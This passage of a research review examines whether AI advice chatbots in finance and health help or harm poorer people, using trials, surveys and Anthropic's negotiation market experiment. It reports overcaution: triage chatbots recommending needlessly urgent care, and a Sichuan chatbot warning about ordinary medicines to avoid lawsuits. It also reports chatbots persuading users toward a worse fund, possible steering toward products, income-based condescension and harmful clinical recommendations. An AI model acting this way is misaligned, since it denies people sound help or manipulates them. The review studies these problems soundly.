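The researchers measured complexity mainly by word and sentence length, and simpler explanations can be better. But even at India's most selective engineering colleges, low-income students got explanations about 0.9 grade levels simpler than their richer classmates did. The models seem to have treated low income as a sign of low ability. This would be harder to detect in financial advice, because some of that advice should depend on income, and a person with $500 should not get the same answer about shares as a person with $500,000.

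### Whether people follow the advice

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 members of South Korean workplace pension plans to divide an imaginary pension balance between eleven products. Each person then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and could change their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. Most people moved towards the advice they saw, but only about halfway. Adding a short explanation to the advice made no detectable difference.

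People might follow saving advice less closely than they followed this investing advice, because moving imaginary money costs nothing, while saving 10% of a small income means spending less every month.

People will also follow bad advice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants chose between two imaginary index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of participants who chose it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbots were just as persuasive when participants learned that they came from a bank with an interest in their choice. De Silva told Blumberg that AI companies may have an incentive to steer users towards particular products, which would be a supply-side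 problem that users could not fix by asking better questions.

A chatbot's instructions also affect whether a conversation helps. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, found in three studies that LLMs designed to correct financial misconceptions could have lasting effects. LLMs told only to discuss a misconception did no better than having people think about it alone, and undirected conversations could strengthen it. People were also less convinced by answers pitched below their level of knowledge. If a model gives simpler answers about money to anyone who mentions a low income, it could therefore be less persuasive to some of them.

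The closest thing to a field trial is *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, an experiment at a large European savings bank in which customers received investment advice from an AI alone or from an AI and a human banker together. The banker's involvement made the advice more appealing, mostly for emotional reasons. The study probably began before ChatGPT existed, so its AI was unlikely to be a chatbot. Choukhmane and colleagues also cite data from an AI investment adviser, where investors acted on its recommendations but those who intervened more got worse returns for the risk they took.

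No completed trial appears to have given people financial advice from an LLM and tracked their real savings or debts. Results from human coaching suggest the real effects could be much smaller than in the simulation. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of financial coaching* (2025), a randomised trial with Catholic Charities Dallas, a year of coaching had no significant effect on clients' credit scores or on how much of their debt was with collection agencies.

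Several trials of AI advice are under way. *The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education* adds AI tools to a college course on personal finance and will measure students' financial behaviour as well as their knowledge, but it runs until May 2027. Aamodt et al. (2025), in *Can Generative AI help Investors Avoid the Disposition Effect?*, plan to test whether ChatGPT can stop people from selling winning investments too early and keeping losing ones too long. Some participants can ask ChatGPT anything, while others get prompts written by the researchers.

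## Chatbots for medical questions

Researchers have tested medical chatbots on the public and in hospitals, whereas trials of financial advice from LLMs have not yet reported effects on people's savings. In a British experiment, models working alone named a correct condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The clearest benefits have come from chatbots that people used before seeing a doctor or therapist, and these do little for people who have access to neither.

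### What gets lost between the model and the user

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,298 people in the United Kingdom on ten medical scenarios. Participants had to say what condition the person in a scenario might have and what that person should do. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they liked.

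| Who answered | Named a correct condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group at naming the condition or deciding what to do. They named the condition nearly two-thirds less often than the models did alone. The models were also much worse at deciding what to do than at naming the condition, so even a user who did as well as the models alone would often have chosen wrongly.

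The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. According to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, 2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect answers. A user who gets several suggestions also has to recognise the right one, which struggling business owners in Kenya may have failed to do.

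People with a medical question have to decide which facts to mention, whereas the participants in Argentina were given the facts with the task. Education might help people decide. For example, someone who doesn't know that a headache with a stiff neck can be a sign of something serious may not mention the stiff neck. This is only a guess, because the abstract gives no results by education or income. The participants in the medical study were also describing an imaginary illness, and people may describe their own pain better or worse.

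Doctors deal with the same problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap", because most tests of medical AI start from a case already written up by an expert. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the doctor's diagnosis based on the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. So patients usually have the necessary information, but someone has to draw it out of them.

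### Chatbots that ask questions

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer chatbot might ask about the stiff neck. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a structured conversation helps. In Google's health app, 802 American adults had 866 conversations, either with an assistant that prepares people for a doctor's appointment or with a chatbot that ran on the same LLM with minimal instructions. The assistant gathered details about the person's health, explained what to expect, and produced a summary and a ranked list of questions for the doctor.

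The assistant's conversations matched the patient's health context 98.9% of the time, a rate 8.5% higher than the plain chatbot's. As with the structured prompt for financial advice, users needed no skill to get this improvement. But the plain chatbot's rate was already about 90%. The researchers all worked for Google, and they evaluated the conversations but not what happened at the appointment or to anyone's health.

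A structured chatbot, which asks the user questions, could in principle help less educated users most, because deciding what information to give may be the hardest part for them. Testing this would require repeating the British experiment with such a chatbot and reporting the results by education level.

### Whether to see a doctor, and how soon

For many users, the most important question is how urgently they need care, which is called triage. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of clear emergencies. It also recommended unnecessarily urgent care in 64.8% of cases that people could have treated at home.

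The first figure may partly reflect the format of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that format affects how often chatbots appear to fail. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 psychiatric cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 each recognised all 28 emergencies, but they put only 42% to 46% of all cases at the right level, mostly because they treated milder problems as more urgent than they were. GPT-5.4 did no better than GPT-4o, so newer models don't automatically solve this.

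Excessive caution from a chatbot hurts poorer people more. An unnecessary trip to a clinic might take an hour out of a salaried employee's afternoon, while a day labourer could lose a day's pay as well as the fare and the clinic's fee. If a chatbot misses an emergency, the mistake is probably also more dangerous for people who don't have a doctor in the family or anyone else who could give a second opinion.

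### Typing errors, spacing and tone

Two people with the same symptoms may also get different answers because they write differently. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used 225 patient cases. Some were questions GPT-4 had written in the voice of invented cancer patients, and others were real Reddit posts. The researchers changed the wording or layout without changing the medical facts, then sent both versions to four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.

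Models vary their answers even when the message stays the same. The researchers measured this variation by sending the original message more than once, then subtracted it from the changes they saw after altering the message. The table shows the remaining change, in percentage points, in answers to whether the patient should manage the problem at home.

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards managing at home | Wrongly changed towards managing at home |
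|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| No capital letters | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Dramatic, colourful tone | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

Gourabathina and colleagues used typing errors and extra spaces to imitate messages from people with limited English or little experience of computers. Typing errors often changed the advice but did not clearly push it towards staying at home (the 1.0 in the table could be due to chance). A dramatic tone had the largest effect. Swapping the patient's gender, in cases where gender was medically irrelevant, had about as much effect as leaving out capital letters.

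This looks more like general instability than a penalty for bad spelling, and Gourabathina and colleagues describe it as brittleness rather than a consistent effect of any one change. A second test, in which models diagnosed simulated patients, fits that interpretation. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every kind of change, including swapping the patient's gender. Most of those cases came from a well-known set of medical exam questions, so the models may have relied partly on memory of the original wording.

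The evidence on limited English is indirect, because no one with limited English wrote any of the altered messages. Besides mistyping words, real second-language writers may choose the wrong term for a symptom or leave it out. A small LLM classified the answers, although the researchers checked its work. All four models tested are several generations old, and current ones may be more consistent.

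Doctors also react to how patients write and speak, but apparently less than chatbots do. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared models with human clinicians on cases that differed only in gender, style or format. The models changed their treatment recommendations more than the clinicians did when gender or style changed. If that still holds, patients who write unusually are worse off in this respect when a chatbot replaces a doctor, though they may still be better off than with no advice.

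### A chatbot that refers people to therapy

The best evidence that a chatbot can reach people whom health services usually miss comes from England, where anyone can refer themselves to the National Health Service's free Talking Therapies for anxiety and depression. People normally do this by phone or with an online form. Some services added a chatbot called Limbic to their websites. It collects the same details as the form, along with the person's symptoms, and its replies include some empathetic wording.

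The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* reviews a study by Habicht and colleagues (2024) of the chatbot Limbic. They compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 similar ones that kept an online form, using data on about 129,400 referrals from the three months before and after each launch.

| Group | Rise in referrals with the chatbot | Rise without it |
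|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.5% | 6% |
| Asian and Asian British people | 39% | 8% |
| Black and Black British people | 40% | 4% |
| Non-binary people | 179% | −5% |

Habicht and colleagues report that referrals rose 15% overall, but the increase from 30,690 to 36,070 is 17.5%. If referrals had grown by 6%, as they did in the other services, there would have been about 3,500 fewer. Waiting times did not get noticeably longer.

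In comments left after the referral, Asian and Black users said more often than white users that the chatbot had made them realise they needed treatment. People from gender minorities more often mentioned that no human was involved, which may have spared them the fear of being judged. But the average comment was only about 51 characters long, and The Mental Elf doubts that such short comments can explain much.

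The services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, so those that did may also have been trying harder to reach minorities in other ways. The team that built the chatbot conducted the study, and its summary, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, calls the chatbot "our digital front door". The study measured referrals rather than recovery, and it grouped people by ethnicity, gender and sexuality but not by income.

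Even so, Limbic contrasts with the exercise programmes. Its users had to do little more than answer questions to get a place in the queue for a human therapist, and it raised uptake (u) most among groups that had used the service less. It gave hardly any medical advice, so we can learn little from the result about chatbots that try to replace the therapist.

### A chatbot before the appointment in Sichuan

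Patients in China book specialists directly and seldom have a family doctor. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomised 12,498 online bookings at a hospital in Sichuan in June and July 2025. Before their appointments, half of the patients got a link to a chatbot that asked about their symptoms and answered questions. The average patient was 45, and 44% were farmers. Consultations lasted about nine minutes, which left little time for explanations.

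Patients used the chatbot before only 17.1% of the visits for which they had access to it. Younger people, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it. The trial also excluded the one-third of patients who arrived without booking online, and they may well have been the least comfortable with technology.

The chatbot still changed what doctors did. The share of patients who left with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points, from about 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points, from about 23%. If the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, the whole effect came from users:

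effect on each user = effect of the offer ÷ share who used it = 4.6 ÷ 0.171 ≈ 27 percentage points

Both changes followed the chatbot's advice. It attached a warning to about 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. When the researchers sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all six were also much more cautious about medicines than about tests. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of being sued over a bad drug recommendation, since unnecessary tests rarely lead to lawsuits.

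It is hard to tell whether patients were better off. Chinese hospitals are known for overprescribing, and Chen and colleagues cite research in which patients of higher status were less likely to get unnecessary treatment recommendations. Poorer patients might therefore gain most from being able to question a prescription. But some of the missing prescriptions may have been needed, and some of the extra tests may have been useless. Total spending did not clearly change. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return within two weeks (1.2 points, barely significant). In a survey that only 13% of patients answered, those with access were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice.

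Any benefit went only to the patients who had the chatbot. Patients who saw the same doctors without it got the same treatment as patients whose doctors never met a chatbot user. Farmers without phones in Rwanda seem to have learned something from neighbours who got texts, but patients without the chatbot learned nothing measurable from those who had it. Chen and colleagues conclude that unequal access to AI "may translate directly into unequal benefits".

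*Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them* describes how a different Chinese team tried to raise use among people who struggle with such tools. Residents of poorly served areas helped to design the chatbot. One older woman said her main fear was not knowing how to start the conversation, so the team made a short video lesson. In a mountainous area, only 40% of consultations were completed because the internet was so slow, so the engineers built a version that needs less data. A randomised trial with more than 2,100 participants found better health awareness and consultations. The paper does not separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the lessons, or report whether anyone became healthier.

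### With a doctor and without one

People who have a doctor can use a chatbot to prepare for an appointment or to question a prescription afterwards, while people without one use it as a substitute. *More than Decision Support* (2026), a study of Chinese patients, found that LLMs stood in for missing primary care by helping people work out what kind of care they needed. On the equaliser view, people without a doctor should gain most, because their alternative is so poor.

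But most people with a phone can search the web, and the British control group, which could do so, did as well as the people given a model. A medical chatbot therefore helps someone without a doctor only as far as it improves on a search engine and common sense, and in that experiment it did not. The benefit might be larger for people who read too poorly to compare websites but can describe a symptom aloud.

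Suppose, for illustration, that people with a doctor make the right decision about a new symptom 85% of the time and people without one 45% of the time. A chatbot that raised these figures to 88% and 65% would cut the gap from 40 points to 23. If it still raised the first figure to 88% by helping people prepare for appointments, but was no better than a web search for people without a doctor, the gap would grow to 43 points.

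Chatbots also often recommend seeing a professional or having a test. People with insurance and a clinic nearby can do that within days, but the recommendation does little for those who can't afford the test. Limbic's users could act on its referral because the therapy was free.

### Giving the advice to the clinician instead

An alternative is to give the AI to the health worker, so that patients benefit without typing anything. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in rich countries, and in Kenya clinical officers with a three-year diploma often do a doctor's job. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for these officers at 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and automatically commented on the officer's notes during the consultation.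 The researchers randomly gave it to 52 of 103 officers, who between them saw more than 9,000 patients in the trial.

Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the assistant and 2.0% of the others. These raw figures are slightly misleading because the assistant was unevenly spread between clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer who had it and 24 saw one who did not. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the plausible range is from 13 fewer to 1 more. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier, non-randomised study of 39,849 visits at the same chain, also found no significant difference in how patients said they were doing.

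The officers' documented work did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had the assistant. But here too, even trained professionals often didn't fully follow good advice. The assistant issued red alerts to flag possible errors or dangers in the notes. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 such alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, yet the officers followed only 20% of them fully and ignored 23%. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions about the alerts unjustified.

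*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) summarises a safety study of AI support in 16 Kenyan clinics. The AI made harmful recommendations in 7.8% of consultations, and clinicians followed them at least partly in 59% of those cases. Follow-up found no patient who was harmed as a result. A patient using a chatbot alone is less likely than a clinician to notice when it recommends the wrong medicine.

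The trial has no results by patients' income. Agweyu and colleagues point out that this chain already audits its care, so the assistant might help more in worse clinics. It is cheap enough to try there, since the model cost 4 cents per patient, and patients whose officers had it spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

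## Who uses AI for advice and who gets the stronger models

The clinical officers in Nairobi got an AI's comments on their notes automatically, but most people have to decide to open a chatbot. Richer and better-educated Americans do so more often. Among Americans who ask AI about their health, poorer people are much more likely to do it because they can't pay for a doctor. The strength of the AI also matters, especially when people compete with each other. In one experiment, people whose AI agent ran on a weaker model got worse prices for second-hand goods and did not seem to notice.

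### Use by income and education

Among Americans in households with incomes of $150,000 or more, 77% had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% in households with incomes below $25,000. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) takes these figures from a US Census Bureau survey released in April 2026, but the survey was conducted from June 16 to 25, 2025 (Census Bureau, *June 2025 HTOPS Household Pulse*, 2026). It sampled about 30,000 households, and *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (Census Bureau, 2026) describes it as an experimental product.

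The figures also count use by anyone in the household, as USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* explains. A parent who never uses AI counts as a user if a teenager in the house does homework with ChatGPT. This may exaggerate the income gap, because higher-income households tend to have more members. The education gap was larger than the income gap. About 75% of people with a bachelor's degree reported use in their household, compared with 30% of people who had not finished high school.

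Income seems to mainly affect whether people start using AI. *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?* analyses answers from 7,209 adults in the same survey and finds that AI use rises strongly with income and education. Among people who already use AI, the number of different things they use it for depends mostly on education and age and little on income.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, and 49% said they used chatbots at least sometimes. The share was 41% among lower-income adults, 49% among middle-income adults and 66% among upper-income adults (Pew Research Center, 2026, full report). For a household of three, "lower" means an income below about $51,900 and "upper" means one above $155,600. A fifth of lower-income adults had heard nothing about AI chatbots, compared with 4% of upper-income adults.

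People also use chatbots for things other than advice. In Pew's survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, but only 20% used them for medical advice. In the Census survey, 4.5% of people said they had used AI instead of hiring a human.

In a June 2026 Pew survey, 34% of adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons, such as working out what was causing a symptom or understanding a lab result (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A Pew Research Center chart from the same survey shows that the share was 44% among college graduates and 23% among people with no education beyond high school. The table compares the income gap in health use with the gaps in general use.

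| Measure | Lowest income group | Highest income group | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in the household used AI in the past two months (June 2025) | 42% | 77% | 35 | 1.8 |
| Ever uses chatbots (February 2026) | 41% | 66% | 25 | 1.6 |
| Ever uses chatbots for health (June 2026) | 28% | 48% | 20 | 1.7 |

The absolute gap is smaller for health than for general use, but only because fewer people in either group ask about health, and the ratio between the groups is about the same.

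Another poll, conducted in May 2026 by the health policy organisation KFF (2026), found that about three in ten of the 2,480 adults surveyed used AI for health information at least monthly. The share was similar across income and education groups. Different income brackets help explain why Pew found a larger gap. KFF's highest income group starts at $90,000, well below the threshold for Pew's top group. In Pew's survey, middle-income adults (33%) were only slightly ahead of lower-income adults (28%), so most of the difference came from people with very high incomes.

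### Whether the gap is closing

The questions and income groups in the table differ, so the drop in the gap from 35 points to 20 isn't evidence of a trend. Use is growing quickly overall, but the overall figures don't show whether poorer people are catching up. Pew found that the share of Americans who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although it changed the wording of its question slightly. KFF's figure for monthly health use rose from 17% in June 2024 to 29% in May 2026.

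The gap in chatbot use between rich and poor might change in the same way as the gap between men and women. In 2024, men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, and by 2026 the difference had almost disappeared. But 27% of men used them every day, compared with 20% of women. If so, poorer people will become as likely as richer people to have tried a chatbot well before they become as likely to use one regularly.

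High earners still use AI at work far more regularly than lower earners do. Bailey cites a poll of American and British workers in which more than 60% of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16% of lower earners. Much of that difference probably reflects the jobs people do. A lawyer has more reason to use a chatbot at work than a bus driver does, but both may need advice about their health and taxes.

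### AI in place of a doctor

Richer people ask chatbots about their health more often, but poorer people who ask are far more likely to do so because they can't afford a doctor's visit. Raynes and Maese's *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults from late 2025. Among people who had recently used AI for health information, 32% of those with household incomes under $24,000 said they had done so because they could not pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% of those with household incomes of $180,000 or more.

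These shares can be combined with Pew's figures for how many people use chatbots for health:

lower income: 28% × 32% ≈ 9% of all adults

upper income: 48% × 2% ≈ 1% of all adults

This estimate is rough because the two surveys used different income cutoffs and definitions of use. It suggests that poorer Americans are several times as likely as rich ones to have used AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor, even though they use AI for health less overall.

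KFF (2026) found a similar pattern in an earlier poll of 1,343 adults. Among people who used AI for health, 32% of those with incomes below $40,000 said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason for doing so, compared with 19% of all such users. A quarter of the lower-income users cited not having a regular provider as a major reason.

In the same poll, 30% of uninsured adults had asked AI about their mental health in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults, but the two groups were about equally likely to have asked about physical health. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* combines KFF's two categories and gives 40% for uninsured people and 31% for insured people. Healthcare Dive describes a Pew survey in which 11% of uninsured people often used AI for health information, compared with 7% of insured people. The difference remained after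 Pew accounted for age and income, so it isn't explained only by uninsured Americans being younger on average.

In Gallup's survey, 14% of recent users of AI for health information said that its advice had led them to skip a doctor's visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese estimate that this amounts to 14 million adults, which seems inconsistent with their other figures. They report that a quarter of adults, or about 67 million people, have ever used AI for health information, and 14% of 67 million is about 9 million.

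Nobody knows how many of these visits were necessary. Skipping a visit for a cold saves a fee and an afternoon, but someone who stays at home with appendicitis could die. West Health, Gallup's partner in the survey, reports that 27% of recent users did not want to pay for a visit and 14% were unable to. People who could afford a visit can still go if they get worse.

The polls show that poorer people need a substitute for a doctor, but not that they have found a good one. In the British experiment by Bean and colleagues, chatbots were no better than the sources people would otherwise have used.

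### Differences between countries

Use of AI also follows income across countries. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares each country's use of Claude with its population:

usage index = country's share of all Claude use ÷ its share of the working-age population

A country scores 1 if its people use Claude as much as the average for all the countries covered. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while Indonesia scored 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The average working-age person therefore used Claude about 23 times as much in Singapore as in Nigeria. Anthropic (2026) repeated the analysis with data from November 2025 and reported that income per person still explained much of the difference between countries.

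Looking only at Claude probably overstates how unequal the world is in this respect, because its users are unusually rich even within the United States. Epoch AI, a research group, pooled three surveys from March and April 2026 and sorted each chatbot's weekly American users by household income.

| Weekly users of | Household income under $50,000 | $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6% | 80% |
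| Microsoft Copilot | 15% | 64% |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 60% |
| Grok | 22% | 56% |
| Google Gemini | 20% | 56% |
| Meta AI | 32% | 37% |
| All US adults | 24% | 50% |

The figures for Claude are less precise than most of the others because only 201 respondents used it. Meta AI is the only one of these chatbots whose users are disproportionately low-income. Meta builds it into WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram, so people come across it in apps they already have. An estimate of worldwide inequality based on Meta AI might differ greatly from one based on Claude.

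### What free and paying users get

Two people who both use a chatbot may get quite different help. The main chatbots have free versions, but paid subscriptions generally allow more use and give access to stronger models. A $20-a-month subscription takes 1.2% of an annual income of $20,000 and 0.24% of an annual income of $100,000. A $200-a-month subscription would take 12% and 2.4%.

Some people get a good model because their employer pays for it. In a March 2026 Ipsos survey, a third of people who used AI for work had a service that their employer provided, while half relied only on free access or a personal subscription. Employers have little reason to buy AI services for hotel cleaners. An office worker may therefore have a stronger model than a cleaner for private questions too, if the employer allows it.

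For many questions a weaker model is probably good enough. In the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was competitive with GPT-5.2, although Google designed it to be fast and cheap. A family that wants to know whether to pay off a credit card or buy shares won't lose much by asking the free version. Limits on use could matter more in a long dispute with a landlord or an insurer, where someone has to upload documents and ask many follow-up questions.

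Advertising is another possible difference. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026. A company that earns money from advertisers has a motive to let them influence its advice, although an advertisement beside an answer does not make the answer worse. Greubel and colleagues found that knowing about a company's interest did not make people harder to persuade. If free versions started to favour advertisers, poorer users would suffer most of the harm.

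### When AI agents bargain with each other

A slightly weaker model does more harm when the person on the other side of a deal has a stronger one, because in a negotiation over price, every dollar one side gains comes from the other. By contrast, decent advice about blood pressure from a free chatbot is just as useful to someone even if a richer person gets better advice.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market the company ran for 69 of its San Francisco employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted to negotiate. Each employee then had an AI agent, a model that acts for a person rather than just answering questions, with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with the employees, who later exchanged the real goods,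 including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets counted for the real exchange, and participants did not find out which until the end.

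The table compares Opus with Haiku. The intervals are approximate because they come from the p-values Anthropic reports, which measure how often chance alone would produce such a result.

| Advantage of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extra money from selling the same item | $2.68 | $0.30 to $5.10 |
| Money saved when buying the same item | $2.45 | $0.50 to $4.40 |
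| Extra deals per person | 2.1 | 0.8 to 3.3 |
| Higher chance that a listed item sold (percentage points) | 6.6 | −0.2 to 13.5 |

The average item cost about $20, so the stronger model was worth roughly 13% of the price to a seller and 12% to a buyer. Some individual differences were much larger. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold it to the same buyer for $38.

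The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Someone who buys a lamp for $14 has no obvious way to tell that another agent would have got it for $12. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. In the survey, participants could see the results of all four markets but not which model had acted for them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference in satisfaction.

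Telling the agent to bargain hard did not make up for a weaker model. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more for their items, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less. Anthropic notes that a different study, by Imas, Lee and Misra, found that people's instructions and personal characteristics affected how well their agents performed, so skill may matter in other settings.

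The participants were AI company employees who volunteered to trade unwanted possessions with colleagues. The price comparison covers only completed deals, which may overstate the advantage if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities. Anthropic sells access to both models and charges more for the stronger one, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But it assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, and it cites a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues that reached similar conclusions about model size and negotiation.

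Even a much smaller advantage would matter for larger sums. If a landlord's AI agent out-negotiated a tenant's by 1% on a rent of $1,200 a month, the tenant would pay an extra $144 a year. Companies can afford the strongest models and spread the cost over thousands of customers. A tenant with a free chatbot may still do better than one who negotiates alone, but no experiment has tested this with real rents or wages.

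### Advice about scarce things

Some advice stops working when everybody has it. Suppose 30 people apply for the same flat. The first to send a letter polished by AI may impress the landlord. Once all 30 send one, the letters no longer help the landlord choose between applicants. The landlord may then rely more on income and credit history, where poorer applicants are weakest.

The same problem arises at a selective college. Suppose 100 equally good students apply for 20 places, and application advice makes a student twice as likely to get in as one without it.

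| Students with advice | Chance of a place with advice | Chance without advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 20% |
| 10 | 36% | 18% |
| 50 | 27% | 13% |
| 90 | 21% | 11% |
| 100 | 20% | n/a |

The first few students to get advice gain a lot and hardly hurt anyone else. As it spreads, each user benefits less and the students without it fall further behind. When everyone has it, each student has the same chance as at the start, but a student who then gave up the advice would see that chance fall to about 10%.

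If richer students use the advice more, it leaves poorer students worse off than if it had never existed. Suppose half of the 100 applicants are rich and half are poor, and 77% of the rich students and 42% of the poor ones use AI, as in the Census survey. Then:

chance without advice = 20 ÷ (2 × 59.5 + 40.5) ≈ 12.5%

chance with advice ≈ 25%

average for rich students = 0.77 × 25% + 0.23 × 12.5% ≈ 22%

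average for poor students = 0.42 × 25% + 0.58 × 12.5% ≈ 18%

Both groups started at 20%. If the advice instead showed every user how to save $200 a year on bank charges, poor people would save an average of $84 and rich people $154 at the same rates of use. The absolute gap would still widen, but both groups would be better off. Most advice about health and saving is like this, because one person can benefit, by lowering their blood pressure for example, without making anyone else worse off.

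Advice about scarce things can bring an overall benefit if it matches people better with what is available, for example by helping a nurse find a flat near the hospital and an accountant find one near the station. Similarly, when a university reaches good students who would never have applied, as Michigan did by promising free tuition, its places may go to people who benefit more from them, even though the number of places stays the same.

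Advice about government benefits can help one family at another's expense if the benefit is in short supply. Anyone who qualifies for a Pell Grant gets one, so a family that learns how to claim does not take the money from another family. But American housing vouchers have long waiting lists, so advice on how to apply mostly changes who gets one. Health advice can also help some people at others' expense. Limbic's chatbot brought thousands more people to free therapy in England without noticeably longer waits, but a service without spare capacity would have had to make someone wait longer.

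## What the cases share and which design choices matter

Who benefits from free advice depends on more than the strength of the model. The table compares the main cases on four factors that determine how much people gain when offered advice: whether they use the service (u), whether the advice they receive is sound (q), whether they act on it (a) and how much acting on it is worth to them (v).

| Case | Open to | Users | Who gained | Where poorer people fell behind |
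|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront after it cut its minimum deposit | Americans with $500 to invest | Upper- and middle-class savers, hardly anyone from the bottom fifth | Middle-class newcomers | u |
| Robo-advice in French workplace savings plans | Employees with a plan | About 2% of them | Small savers most, in percentage returns | No step found |
| Digital exercise programmes | Trial volunteers | Unclear | Better-off participants | u or a |
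| Texts about lime in Kenya and Rwanda | Farmers with a phone | Everyone on the senders' lists | About 2 in 100, with no clear difference by farm size | u, because many had no phone |
| Earnings figures in Dominican schools | Boys finishing primary school | All boys at the chosen schools | The less poor boys | a |
| Help with the US student aid form | Families earning under $45,000 | Tax customers who joined the trial | Young dependants, but few independent adults | Unknown, as no richer families took part |
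| AI business adviser in Kenya | Small business owners | Nearly 90% of high and low performers | Possibly high performers, while low performers lost | a, for low performers, who were not necessarily poor |
| AI help with one email in Argentina | Adults in an online study | People with the assistant on their screen | Less educated people most | No step found |
| Simulated financial advice from an LLM | Imaginary people | Everyone, by assumption | Nearly everyone | q, for people who knew less about finance |
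| Medical chatbots in Britain | Adults with imaginary symptoms | Everyone in the chatbot groups | Nobody, compared with other sources | Unknown |
| Limbic's therapy referrals in England | Visitors to some services' websites | Asian, Black and non-binary people's referrals rose most | Unknown, as the study measured referrals only | Unknown |
| Chatbots for health questions in the US | Everyone | 28% of lower-income and 48% of upper-income adults | Unknown | u |

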